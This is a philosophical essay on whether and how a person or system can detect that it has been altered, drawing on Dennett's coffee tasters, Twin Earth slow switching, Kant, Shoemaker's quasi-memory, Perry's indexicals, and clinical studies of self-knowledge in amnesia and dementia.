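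If this is right, the diary argument doesn't apply directly to Chase. He did drink a cup of coffee six years ago, so his memory of it, however distorted, is a memory of something. The argument also doesn't apply to a woman who writes "irritable" in her diary, because other people understand the word and her husband can disagree with the entry. But Wittgenstein's remark that justification means appealing to something independent still applies to both of them.

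In section 270 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes how an independent check can make an inner sign useful. His diarist discovers that whenever he has a certain sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can then tell that his blood pressure is rising without the instrument, and it no longer matters whether he identifies the sensation correctly. By analogy, a vague feeling of being off could be a good sign of an alteration even if nobody could say whether it was the same feeling each time.

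But the feeling is useful only because he first compared it with the instrument. His nerves might later change so that the two no longer matched, and he would need the instrument to find out. Dennett says much the same about fever. Unless Chase has checked his feverish feelings against a thermometer, his belief that he can accurately sense a fever is no better than a hunch.

### Moved in his sleep

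Chase could at least notice that he no longer liked the coffee. Another thought experiment is meant to show that what a person thinks can change without any difference he could notice. It relies on externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In the thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth are alike inside, and neither knows any chemistry. According to externalists, Oscar's word "water" refers to water, while his double's refers to XYZ.

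The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a version of the Twin Earth thought experiment that the philosopher Tyler Burge discussed in 1988. Secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. At first, he still means water by "water". After a long time drinking the liquid there, XYZ, and talking about it with his neighbours, his word and the thoughts he uses it to express come to be about XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar notices nothing, and it seems that he couldn't tell by reflection which liquid his thoughts are about, which raises the question of whether he knows what he is thinking.

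Burge answers that Oscar does know what he is thinking. Oscar can't judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, so making the judgement is enough to make it true. If "water" has come to mean XYZ for him, it means XYZ throughout the judgement, and he is still right. Burge intends this argument to cover only thoughts a person is having at that moment.

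Boghossian (1989), in *Content and self-knowledge*, argued that if externalism is true, we could not know our own minds. One of his arguments turns on memory. Suppose that Oscar thought about water last year and has since been switched:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew last year.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know today that he was thinking about water last year.
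4. So he did not know it last year either.

People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, so the first premise is not the truism it appears to be. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he enters a region full of fake barns, because he can no longer rule out that it is one of them, even though he has forgotten nothing. Several philosophers, including Peter Ludlow, add that Oscar's memories may have changed. On their view, what he recalls on Twin Earth as last year's thought about water is now a thought about XYZ, so he has lost the old thought though nothing has gone wrong in his brain. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both proponents and critics of the argument have overlooked the science of memory. The complaint is fair, since whether memories change in this way seems at least partly an empirical question.

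Burge's reply may well show that Oscar knows what he is thinking now, but it does not help him recognise a change, which requires comparing today's thought with last year's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of externalism usually concede that he cannot tell a thought about water from one about XYZ by reflection. If Ludlow is right about memory, Oscar's memory has changed along with his thought, so comparing the two will wrongly suggest that nothing has changed.

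Burge also holds that people are entitled to rely on their judgements about their own thoughts, because critical reasoning would be impossible otherwise, and that this entitlement survives the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* says that it may not be obvious why, or even whether, it does. Even if it does, someone entitled to trust a judgement may still be unable to detect that its content has changed.

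Someone who has just had brain surgery or started a new drug has a real reason to wonder whether her standards have moved. It is little help to tell her that such changes are science fiction, and that ordinary people do not need to rule out secret agents, just as ordinary drivers do not need to rule out fake barns. Ludlow argued in 1995 that switches happen all the time, even in ordinary life. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between British and American English, so an American who moved to London might come to mean a different vegetable by "endive" without realising it. His critics answer that people who move quickly back and forth between groups do not count, because the change is supposed to take time.

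It is doubtful, however, that Oscar has been altered in the sense used here. His brain may work exactly as it did on Earth, and if it does, he would be right to say so. Philosophers who reject externalism would add that his thoughts have not changed either. The case shows that two thoughts can seem the same to the thinker but be about different things. Oscar would need a chemist or a confession from the agents to learn of that difference, while the American in London would only need to read the label in a shop.

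### Evidence that could separate them

Sanborn can start by asking what else has changed. If tea, soup and roast chicken all became dull in the same month as the coffee, the change is more likely to be in his tongue than in his standards. If he has stopped liking only cheap coffee and now enjoys expensive coffee, his standards have probably risen. His memories support each other in such cases because a fault in his memory of coffee would not have affected his memory of soup. The fifth premise of Dennett's argument seems too strong for these cases.

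But comparing memories works best for partial changes. If Sanborn had become fussier about everything he eats and drinks, he would like all of it less, but he would also like it less if his whole tongue had lost its sensitivity, so comparing memories could not tell him which had happened. The victim of the prank has the same problem. If the surgeon reversed only what she remembers about grass, she could detect the tampering from her memories of limes and billiard tables. If he reversed every memory of colour, then grass, sky and blood would all look wrong together, and remembering more coloured things would not help because those memories would have been reversed too. Comparing memories does not help Chase after he has adapted, or Oscar, because their memories already agree with the present.

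Tests of discrimination don't depend on what Chase likes. Dennett suggests giving him coffees, teas and wines without telling him what they are, then seeing whether he recognises them when he tastes them again a few minutes later. If he can't, his claim to know that a coffee tastes the same as it did six years ago is worth very little. If he does very well and also knows a lot about what makes a good coffee, he is more likely to be the sophisticated drinker he says he is.

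But passing this test would not show that the coffee still tastes the same to him. If everything now tasted duller by the same amount, he might still tell the drinks apart, as people in sunglasses can still tell red from green. Blind tasting detects a loss of sensitivity well but a uniform shift poorly. A record of which differences he could taste six years ago, and at what concentrations, would be a better baseline because neither his memory nor his preferences could have changed it.

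Such tests can also locate a fault. Dennett cites a patient, described by Geschwind and Fusillo in 1966, who could not name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name. Yet he sorted colours without error and matched them to pictures of objects. His verbal answers suggested that he could not see colours properly, but the sorting shows that he could distinguish them and that his trouble was connecting them with their names.

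Physiological evidence can go further, since it can identify the part that has changed. It would settle the case of the surgeon's prank, because doctors who found the signals in the optic nerve reversed would know which operation the surgeon had performed. Dennett's own example is an illusion in which people see edges that are not there. A 1984 study found that some neurons at a fairly early stage of vision respond to these illusory edges as strongly as to real ones. This suggests that the illusion arises early, and not, as researchers had often assumed, when the brain interprets what the eyes have delivered. The finding does not prove this, since later stages might send signals back. A similar anomaly between Sanborn's taste buds and his judgement would support his story, but doctors could recognise it as an anomaly only if they knew how his nerves used to respond, or how other people's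 do.

Small changes in both the system and its standard are harder to identify. Suppose Chase's taste has shifted a little, his standards have risen less than he thinks, and he now takes longer to judge a coffee. Dennett points out that his brain might be compensating for the altered taste, or he might just be considering the coffee more carefully. Chase's own opinion can't settle which, because it also depends on both his taste and his standards. Outside observers usually have better evidence, and he could match it only by running the same tests on himself.

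## Does noticing a change require a lasting self?

Suppose Chase had tested his own palate every year and could now see his scores falling. It seems obvious that one man must have lasted through all those years, or there would be nobody to notice the fall. The persistence answer rests on this thought, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To notice that it has changed, a system has to compare an earlier state of itself with a later one.
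2. Comparing two states takes one subject with access to both.
3. So only a subject that lasts from the earlier state to the later one can notice its own change.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because anyone who never relates the two states can change without noticing. The second premise is partly right. If one nurse knows what a patient's temperature was yesterday and another knows what it is today, but they never speak, neither knows that it has risen. Kant gives a similar case in his *Critique of Pure Reason*, where several beings each think one word of a verse and so nobody thinks the verse. Philosophers had concluded that a thought can only belong to a single, indivisible soul. Kant answers that nobody can prove this from concepts alone. Several things acting together might produce the unity of a thought, just as the motions of a body's parts add up to the motion of the body.

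But the second premise doesn't say when the subject needs this access. A nurse who started work this morning can read yesterday's temperature on the chart, take today's, and see that it has risen. If "access" means having both figures in front of her now, the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because she wasn't there yesterday. The conclusion does follow if "access" means having been there for both readings, but then the premise is false, because she noticed the change without having been there for the first one.

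A defender of the argument will say that the nurse noticed a change in the patient, not in herself. That is true, and the patient did have to last from one day to the next, since the temperatures of two different people would not show a change in anyone. But only whoever changes has to last, and the observer need not. When a woman takes her own temperature on both days, she is both patient and observer. She has to last only because she is the patient, though it is easy to think that noticing the rise requires it too.

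### Kant's elastic balls

The persistence argument goes back to Kant. In the First Analogy and the Refutation of Idealism, both in the *Critique*, he argues that we can experience change only in relation to something that lasts. But in the Refutation, the lasting thing has to be outside the mind, which hardly supports the need for a lasting inner self. In a later chapter, on fallacious arguments about the soul, Kant denies that we find anything lasting when we look inward. The thought "I" accompanies all our other thoughts, but for all we can prove, it may be in flux too.

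Kant illustrates this in a footnote at page A363 of the first edition. When an elastic ball hits a similar ball head-on, it passes on its whole motion. He asks us to imagine a series of thinking things in which each passes all its states, including those it received, to the next, together with its awareness of them. The last would be aware of all the earlier states as its own, yet it would not have been the same person throughout.

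Suppose the first thing in such a series was calm and the fifth is irritable. The fifth is aware of both states and can compare them as well as any lasting subject could. It will wrongly conclude "I used to be calm", though it has never been calm. Kant argues only that we couldn't tell from the inside if we were like this, and that an outside observer would have no reason to accept someone's sense of being the same as proof that she is.

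A system can detect a difference only if it has an accurate baseline and a reading of its present state when it compares them. "I was altered" is true only if the speaker existed earlier and something has since changed how it works. The last thing in Kant's series can detect the difference, but its claim to have been altered is false.

The conclusion of the persistence argument is still true in one sense. A person can notice that she has changed only if she has, and she can have changed only if she existed before. But this requirement concerns what she notices rather than her ability to notice it. Similarly, someone can notice a fire only if there is one, but we don't usually count the fire as part of that person's ability to observe.

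### Memory and quasi-memory

Someone might reply that the things in Kant's series don't actually remember anything. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) reports that Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, held that remembering something implies having existed at the time. Bishop Butler had already objected to Locke that awareness of being the same person presupposes being the same person, so it can't be what makes someone the same person. If remembering does imply having existed at the time, memory differs from the nurse's chart, because a woman who knows from memory how she used to be must have lasted since then.

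Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, argues that memory can mislead us about who other people were in a way that it usually can't about ourselves. Suppose a man remembers John shouting that President Johnson should be impeached. Even if his memory is perfect, he may be wrong about who shouted, because it may have been John's double. If he remembers shouting it himself, his memory may be false, but he can't remember the shouting accurately and be wrong only about who did it. There are exceptions, such as when he remembers seeing himself blush in a mirror but may have seen his twin.

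Shoemaker then asks whether this is a deep fact about knowledge of the past or just a rule for using the word "remember". He imagines quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. If I quasi-remember shouting, I can infer that somebody shouted, but Roache (2006) points out in *A defence of quasi-memory* that this doesn't settle whether it was me.

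Derek Parfit took up the idea. Klein and Nichols quote the definition from his 1984 book, on which a person has an accurate quasi-memory if she seems to remember an experience, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory causally depends on it in the right kind of way. This lets philosophers who follow Locke explain personal identity through memory while avoiding Butler's complaint that such explanations assume identity from the start.

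The causal condition matters a great deal for noticing change. Shoemaker considers what would happen without it, if a quasi-memory only had to match some experience that somebody once had. A person might then quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom, even though the first half matched what one observer saw and the second half matched what another observer saw on a different hill. No stone need have rolled all the way down. Similarly, a woman who quasi-remembered being calm and then irritable could not conclude that anyone had changed, because the calm person and the irritable one might have been different people. An accurate description of an earlier state is therefore useful as a baseline only if it comes from a particular individual whom the reader can, at least in principle, trace.

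The causal condition makes such tracing possible. Shoemaker imagines surgeons putting Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The resulting man, Brownson, has apparent memories that fit Brown's life and, more importantly, would have been different if Brown's life had been different. Since nobody else has inherited Brown's memories in this way, Shoemaker concludes that Brownson is Brown. A written record should depend on what it records in the same way. If a woman wrote "calm" in her diary every evening however she had behaved, the diary would not be a record of her temper, even if she was always calm.

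If Jones split in two like an amoeba, both of the resulting people would quasi-remember his life. They could not both be Jones, because they are not each other. Shoemaker says that in a world where people split, quasi-remembering an action from the inside would create only a presumption that one had done it, which would stand until there was evidence of a split. The presumption is very safe for us because people don't split, not because of anything in the memory itself, so a system that someone could copy has less reason to rely on it.

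A quasi-memory with the right cause provides everything the comparison uses, whether or not its owner was there for the remembered event. This holds even if Reid and Butler are right, as they may well be, that strictly remembering an event requires having been there.

### "This has changed" and "I have changed"

Even someone with an accurate record from the right source may not realise that it is about them. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round and round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

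No name or description can replace "I" here. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In a variation, he sees himself in a mirror but doesn't recognise himself. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess", and pushes his cart faster to catch the man.

Suppose a hospital patient finds some recordings and notices that the woman in bed 12 speaks much more slowly than she did last month. The patient is the woman in bed 12, but she doesn't know her bed number or recognise her voice. Her baseline, her reading of the present state and her comparison are all accurate, yet she will call a nurse for the woman in bed 12 and not think of asking for help herself. Similarly, a system can detect that some system differs from its record without knowing that it is that system, and so without knowing that it has changed.

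She also needs to know when her information dates from. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years without updating his beliefs and so still thinks he is a young man. Perry also describes a man who wrote a hikers' guide to a wilderness and is now lost there. He believes everything in the guide, and it is all true, but he can't use it to get out until he realises that the path in front of him is the Mt. Tallac trail. A system might have an excellent description of itself and not know that it was the thing described, or that the description was ten years old.

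Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" each believe something about a different person, but they are all in the same kind of state, which leads each to look in her own cart. On this account, a system that recognises that it has been altered must be in a state that leads it to check itself, or at least to distrust its own results.

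*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) challenges Perry's view that some indexicals are essential, arguing that agents can generally act without taking into account the relation between the word "I" and the person it refers to. A machine whose fault signal runs straight to its own brakes may be an example, because the signal stops the right machine without the machine having to work out which one it is. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally intended. Either way, the wiring helps only while the signal comes from inside the machine. If the machine has to consult a log that might belong to any machine of the same make, something must establish whose log it is.

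People who remember an experience from the inside usually don't have to work out whose it was. A woman who remembers losing her temper doesn't first identify an angry person and then judge that it was her. If she reads about the episode in a diary or a medical chart, she has to identify herself from a name, some handwriting or another person's word, and she can get it wrong.

A record can therefore show her that she has been altered only if her earlier state shaped what the record contains, the history from that state leads to her and not to someone else, and she takes the record to be about herself. She doesn't need to remember making it. Shoemaker mentions a man who completely forgets an event and learns of it again from a friend he once told about it. He isn't remembering the event, although his knowledge does go back to his own experience. Learning about his past this way may help him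 find out that he has changed just as well as remembering it would.

### Does the past have to feel like one's own?

William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that people connect themselves to their past largely by feeling. In his example, Peter and Paul wake up in the same bed, and Peter recalls his own thoughts from the night before with a "warmth and intimacy" that he doesn't feel for Paul's, so he never confuses the two. James compares this to a rancher picking out his cattle from a mixed herd by their brand. He traces the warmth mainly to the feeling of one's own body and thinking. Past selves strike us as ours when they share this warmth and seem continuous with the present self.

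For James, judging that I am the same as yesterday is like judging that a pen is the same as yesterday, and it can be just as mistaken. He sees no need for a lasting owner behind the passing thoughts. Adapting Kant's example of elastic balls that pass their motion along, he supposes that each thought takes over the one before it, as a line of herdsmen might inherit the same cattle. The common-sense objection is that a rancher brands his cattle because he already owns them, so the branding can't be what makes them his. James replies that a lasting owner would add nothing that anyone could observe.

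On this account, very large alterations are hard to recognise as changes in oneself. James describes a man whose habits and bodily feelings all change overnight, or who recalls his past only coldly, as facts he is sure happened. Such a man says he is a changed person, disowns his former self and takes a new name. He has noticed a difference, but the more thorough the alteration, the less the earlier state will seem to be his, and at some point he may think he has replaced somebody rather than changed.

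Critics of quasi-memory doubt that a memory can stop being one's own and still be a memory. Gareth Evans objected to quasi-memory in 1982, and John McDowell later argued that the newer theories of identity still face the kind of objection Butler raised against Locke. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) rejects McDowell's argument. As Klein and Nichols present her argument, Marya Schechtman holds that removing the "mine" from an apparent memory either turns it into a delusion or leaves it still presupposing that the rememberer had the experience. In her view, what a memory is about can't be separated from its being one's own.

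Schechtman also holds that a memory's meaning depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so some of its meaning is lost when it moves to a different mind. If so, an implanted memory would be a doubtful baseline. A placid woman's memory of being "furious" might record a mood that an irritable woman would hardly notice. *Further thoughts on memory* argues instead that a memory's content depends on the person's relations to the physical and social world, and cites amnesia and multiple personality as evidence against Schechtman's view. On this view too, a memory may not keep its meaning when it moves, since someone may also move to new surroundings, as Oscar did.

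Klein and Nichols answer Schechtman's dilemma with the case of R.B., a 43-year-old engineer who was hit by a car while riding his bicycle in 2002. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will, such as a family day at the beach or studying with friends at university, and other people confirmed the events. But none of the scenes felt like his. Recalling the beach, he said, was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". His memories of events after the accident felt normal. Over about eight months, the feeling of ownership came back for one old memory at a time, in no order he could make out.

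R.B.'s recollections were accurate, so it is hard to call them delusions, but he didn't experience the boy on the beach as himself. Klein and Nichols conclude that the sense of ownership is separate from the rest of a memory. They know of no other well-documented case quite like his, and much of the evidence is his own description of how remembering felt. But if his description is right, this case is enough to refute the claim that remembering always includes a sense of ownership.

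R.B.'s accident had left him unable to walk. He knew that he had once walked, but he didn't feel that the person who walked had been him. He therefore felt no loss, and relearning to walk was like taking up something new. On James's account, a man who recalls his past so coldly would disown it, and emotionally R.B. did. Yet he took no new name and said he never doubted intellectually that the past was his. He suggested that this was because his memories fitted a continuous pattern leading up to the present. So a person can apparently know that he has been altered without feeling that the earlier state was his, provided he can work out that it was, though he seems to need the feeling in order to mind the change.

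### A copy with a short temper

Suppose a machine scans Clara, a patient woman, while she sleeps and builds a copy of her in the next room. The copy is exact except for one error, which gives her a short temper. She wakes with all of Clara's memories and knows nothing about the machine. When a nurse brings her cold tea, she shouts at him. She remembers laughing off cold tea many times, so she thinks she has become bad-tempered overnight.

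According to the self-description answer, she has done everything needed to recognise an alteration. She reads her own temper correctly. Her memories of Clara's patience are accurate, and they would have been different if Clara had been. She compares the two and rightly suspects that something went wrong during the night.

On the persistence answer, the copy is mistaken when she says "I used to be patient" or "I have been altered". Clara is still asleep next door, and the copy did not exist yesterday. The copy has had a short temper for as long as she has existed, like the watch that was slow from the start. Something went wrong when she was made, but nothing has altered her.

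I think the persistence answer correctly explains why her claim is false, but its being false doesn't affect how she reached it. If someone had instead damaged Clara's own brain in the night, with the same effect on her temper, Clara would have woken with the same memories, shouted at the same nurse and reached the same conclusion, which in her case would have been true. Neither woman could tell by reflection which of the two she was.

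It is less clear whether the altered Clara would know that she had been altered. In our world, she presumably would, because nobody copies people and she has no reason to consider that possibility. In a hospital that copied patients every night, she would be right but perhaps only by luck, like the driver who sees a real barn among fake ones. Whether she knew would then depend on what the hospital did to other patients, which she could only find out by asking.

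The copy could make a safer claim, such as "I am less patient than the woman whose life I remember". This is true whether she is Clara or a copy, and so is the claim that something changed a patient character into an irritable one between those memories and this morning. If the nurse told her about the machine, she would have to give up the belief that she used to be patient, but she could keep the rest. She might still want the error corrected. Shoemaker argues that people who often split would probably feel pride and remorse about what they quasi-remembered, even if they had not strictly done it themselves. The copy may similarly regard Clara's patience as something she has lost.

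If the machine had destroyed Clara while scanning her, the verdict would be harder. On a theory like Shoemaker's, the copy might then be Clara, because nobody else would carry on her memories. That would depend on whether the scan counted as the right kind of causal link, and Shoemaker gives no general account of which links count. If the copy is Clara, "I have been altered" is true. Philosophers who think a person is a living organism would say that Clara has died and the copy is someone new. Yet the copy's memories, temper and reasoning are the same whichever theory is right, and whether or not Clara survived the scan.

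Finally, suppose that the machine copies Clara's body and her usual temperament but gives the copy the memories of another patient, Dora, who is shy and still lives down the corridor. Clara has always been outgoing, and so is the copy. The copy chats happily to the nurse, remembers a lifetime of dreading strangers and concludes that she has lost her shyness. She has compared two states correctly, and they do differ. But this time even the safer claim, that a character changed along the way, is false, because nothing turned a shy character into an outgoing one. She has compared Dora's past with Clara's temperament, much as Shoemaker's observer combined two halves of a descent from two different hills. If Dora had been outgoing and the machine had mistakenly made the copy of Clara shy, the copy would again have noticed a difference, but she would have remembered the wrong history for it.

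The number of memories that came from Dora would matter. Shoemaker imagines a world in which blood carries memories, so that a transfusion leaves the patient with a few of the donor's. The patient would still be the same person, because most of her memories would come from her own past, and a memory that fitted badly with the others might make her suspicious. If all of the copy's memories are Dora's, they will fit together perfectly, so checking one against another will not help her. She would do better to look for evidence outside her memories, such as a scar that none of them explains or a visitor who calls her Clara.

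## Self-descriptions in amnesia and dementia

The copy with Dora's memories went wrong because she had a lifetime of memories, none of them about her. Some patients have the reverse problem. They cannot recall anything they have done, but they can still say what they are like. These patients are a good test of how much a person can learn about herself from a description when she cannot remember the events behind it.

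Psychologists call memory of particular events episodic memory, and general knowledge, such as that lemons are sour, semantic memory. A woman who says she is stubborn may be thinking of particular quarrels, or she may just know it as a fact about herself. One theory is that people judge their traits by going back over remembered occasions. If that is right, a woman who loses her episodic memory also loses her idea of what she is like, which is a problem for the self-description answer. Another theory is that people look up conclusions they drew and stored long ago. In that case, her description of herself can outlast her memories of the experiences it came from.

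*Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* (Klein, 2013) summarises over a dozen experiments with healthy people that favour the second theory, that of stored conclusions. If judging whether "stubborn" describes you brings stubborn episodes to mind, you should be quicker to recall such an episode straight afterwards. People generally were not, except in certain situations where the theory of stored conclusions predicted they would be. A critic can reply that the episodes came to mind too faintly for the test to detect, but this cannot be true of someone who has no episodes to recall.

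### W.J., who forgot her first months at college

W.J. was an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall. Five days later, she could not remember any event from the previous six or seven months, which covered her whole time at college. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, read her 24 common words and asked her for a memory from the past six months related to each. She recalled none, while three other students recalled one for 96% of the words. But she still knew which classes she had taken and her teachers' names.

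The researchers then gave her 80 adjectives and asked how well each had described her since she came to college, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "definitely". Four weeks later, when her memory had returned, she rated herself at college again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For two women with normal memories who did the same, the correlation was 0.78. W.J.'s first ratings also matched her boyfriend's ratings of her (0.65) as closely as the other two women's matched their partners'. She accepted 19 unflattering adjectives, such as "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, so she wasn't simply flattering herself.

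W.J. might have been describing her high school self, whom she still remembered. To check this, the researchers had also asked her, while she was amnesic, to rate herself as she had been in high school. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, compared with 0.74 for her amnesic ratings of her college self. So her amnesic description of her college self seems to have included something she had learned at college, though the difference between the correlations is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The researchers also admit that the adjectives may have brought back a few episodes that the 24 words had missed.

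The high-school ratings, meant only as a check, also show that W.J. could describe herself both at school and at college while amnesic, and that she kept the two descriptions at least partly apart. She could presumably have said how she had changed since school without remembering any events from college. But as far as anyone reported, her injury affected her memory and not her temperament, so her case can't show what happens to a self-description when an injury changes the person it describes.

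People's knowledge of their own traits does not always survive memory loss so well. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who lost memories of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen. He was less certain about his traits than other people were about theirs.

### K.C., whose personality changed

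K.C. went off the road on his motorcycle, was unconscious for about three days, and permanently lost all his episodic memories. According to *Priming in Retrograde Amnesia*, he was alert and cooperative at a neurological examination in December 1986, but strikingly apathetic, with flattened emotions. The accident had profoundly changed his personality, and he could not remember anything that had happened to him since.

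The psychologist Endel Tulving reported in 1993 that K.C. could nevertheless describe himself. K.C. rated a list of adjectives twice. His two sets of answers agreed 78% of the time, and they agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) add in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that K.C.'s ratings were comparable to his mother's ratings of him as he was at the time, not as he had been before the accident. Tulving concluded that K.C. had learned what he was now like in the same way he knew other facts about the world.

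Much of the 73% agreement could arise by chance. If two people each answered yes at random to 70% of the adjectives and no to the rest, they would agree on about 58% of them. But chance would also have made K.C.'s ratings agree with his mother's description of his old self, so it does not explain why they matched her description of his new self better.

K.C. could learn about his new personality from events he could not remember. Klein's explanation is that people update their impression of someone as they observe the behaviour, so they do not need to recall the episodes later. K.C.'s semantic memory was largely undamaged, so he could retain the updated impression. Klein allows that unconscious memories of the events might also have contributed, and that current methods cannot rule this out.

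Juskenaite and colleagues doubt that K.C. relied on a stored description of himself. On their account, a person can instead judge whether he is independent by imagining a problem and noticing whether he feels inclined to solve it himself. After a cardiac arrest, D.B. could not recall a single event from his life. His ratings of himself agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not agree with her ratings of herself. The account would explain this difference, because D.B. could notice his own inclinations but not hers. The researchers who studied him, however, inferred that knowledge of one's own traits is stored separately and is unusually resistant to brain damage.

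Deciding between these explanations would require testing a patient soon after his personality changed, before he had time to learn about the change. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study. Under either explanation, K.C.'s ratings are not evidence that he knew he had changed. He had an up-to-date self-description on Tulving's explanation, and assessed himself anew whenever anyone asked on Juskenaite and colleagues'. He could have done either without knowing what he had been like before the accident, just as someone can know that she weighs 70 kilos without knowing whether she has gained weight.

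### K.R., who described her earlier self

*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes K.R., a 76-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease who had worked as a school guidance counsellor for 35 years. She could not name a pencil and sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. Her guesses at how long she had lived in her care home ranged from two months to 14 years. Her family said that the disease had changed her personality dramatically, but she seemed unaware of the change.

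K.R. went through a list of traits twice, two weeks apart, answering yes or no to whether each described her. Her answers were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sessions. They did not correlate significantly with how other people currently saw her, at 0.31 for her daughter's ratings and −0.11 for those of a caregiver at the home. The correlations were higher with ratings of her personality before the illness, at 0.59 for her daughter's and 0.79 for her son-in-law's. K.R. seemed to be describing her earlier personality fairly accurately, rather than her current one.

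The same thing happened when she described other people. Her ratings of her daughter, whom she had known for decades, agreed well with the daughter's own (0.65). She had known the caregiver for two and a half years, but her ratings of him hardly agreed with his own (0.18), or even with the ratings she gave him two weeks later (0.34). Two healthy women of about her age at the same home, who had known him for about as long, rated him much as he rated himself. K.R. had apparently kept her knowledge of people from before she became ill but could not update it.

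The figure of 0.79 is weaker evidence about K.R. herself than it seems. The researchers report no rating by the son-in-law of her current personality, so the only direct comparison is the daughter's, which rose from 0.31 to 0.59. Both relatives were also judging from memory. A daughter who misses her mother as she used to be may remember her as nicer than she was, and most people think rather well of themselves, so two flattering descriptions could agree without either being accurate. This doubt does not apply to the ratings of the caregiver, which are good evidence that K.R. had stopped learning what people were like.

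K.R.'s self-description remained stable even though she had changed, so its stability did not help her. Consistent answers in other studies of the disease may likewise mean either that patients know themselves well or that they have learned nothing about themselves for years. *Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* (2013) found that 16 patients' answers about their identity remained consistent over two weeks, but suggests that the patients may have been unable to update them. In *Boosting Autobiographical Memory and the Sense of Identity of Alzheimer Patients*, only three of 20 patients significantly changed their pattern of answers between two assessments.

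Klein explains the difference between K.C. and K.R. by their semantic memory, which was largely intact in him and badly damaged in her. A newer group study, *Who Are You?*, makes K.C. look less typical. It followed seven people who could no longer form new lasting memories after damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes. They rated their own personalities repeatedly over a year and gave stable answers, but their caregivers disagreed with them. The disagreement shrank when the caregivers rated them retrospectively. These patients seem to have been more like K.R., though they did not have her disease. There are too few patients to tell whether K.C. was an exception or whether the details of the brain damage determine which of the two a patient resembles.

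### Patients who update some traits and not others

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, studied 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Frontotemporal dementia often changes behaviour and personality before it affects memory much. Each participant filled in a personality questionnaire about themselves. A close relative filled it in twice, describing the participant as they were now and as they had been before the illness, or some years earlier for healthy participants. The questionnaire covers eight aspects of how people treat others, on a scale where the average is 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

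The patients with frontotemporal dementia described themselves as they used to be on six of the eight aspects, and the other two were too close to call. The patients with Alzheimer's disease were closer to their earlier selves on four and to their present selves on two. The healthy participants were never closer to their earlier selves. Some of the average differences, in points on the scale, were as follows:

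| Patients and trait | Change reported by relatives | Self-rating minus relatives' rating now | Self-rating minus relatives' rating of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal, aloof | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Frontotemporal, submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Frontotemporal, warm | −7.4 | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Alzheimer's, submissive | +12.8 | −12.3 | +0.5 |
| Alzheimer's, dominant | −16.9 | +6.1 | −10.8 |

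On aloofness, the patients with frontotemporal dementia had changed by about 22 points, but their self-descriptions had hardly changed. The group as a whole showed the same pattern as K.R. On warmth, however, these patients rated themselves higher than their relatives thought they had been even before the illness. An outdated self-description would not produce that result, so the patients were probably also flattering themselves somewhat.

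In the last row, relatives thought that the patients with Alzheimer's disease had become 16.9 points less dominant, and the patients rated themselves 10.8 points lower than they would have if nothing had changed. On average, the patients seem to have taken in nearly two thirds of the change. A wish to look good can't easily explain this, because the questionnaire pairs dominance with self-assurance, which such a patient would be unlikely to give up. Individual patients varied a lot, though. Every patient may have partly updated their self-description, or some may have updated completely and others not at all.

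All these comparisons assume that the relatives' descriptions are accurate. An exhausted husband may judge his wife's present behaviour harshly and remember her earlier behaviour fondly. He would then report a bigger change than there was, which would make her view of herself look more outdated than it is. Rankin and colleagues point to earlier evidence that relatives of people with dementia tend to agree with each other about a patient's personality. That agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but relatives who live through the same illness may share a bias.

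### The petrified self

In *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2009), Mograbi, Brown and Morris proposed that many people with the disease don't realise what it has done to them because they cannot form the new memories they would need to update what they know about themselves. Anosognosia means being unaware of one's own illness or disability. On this account, patients are left with an idea of themselves that they formed long ago, which the researchers call the petrified self.

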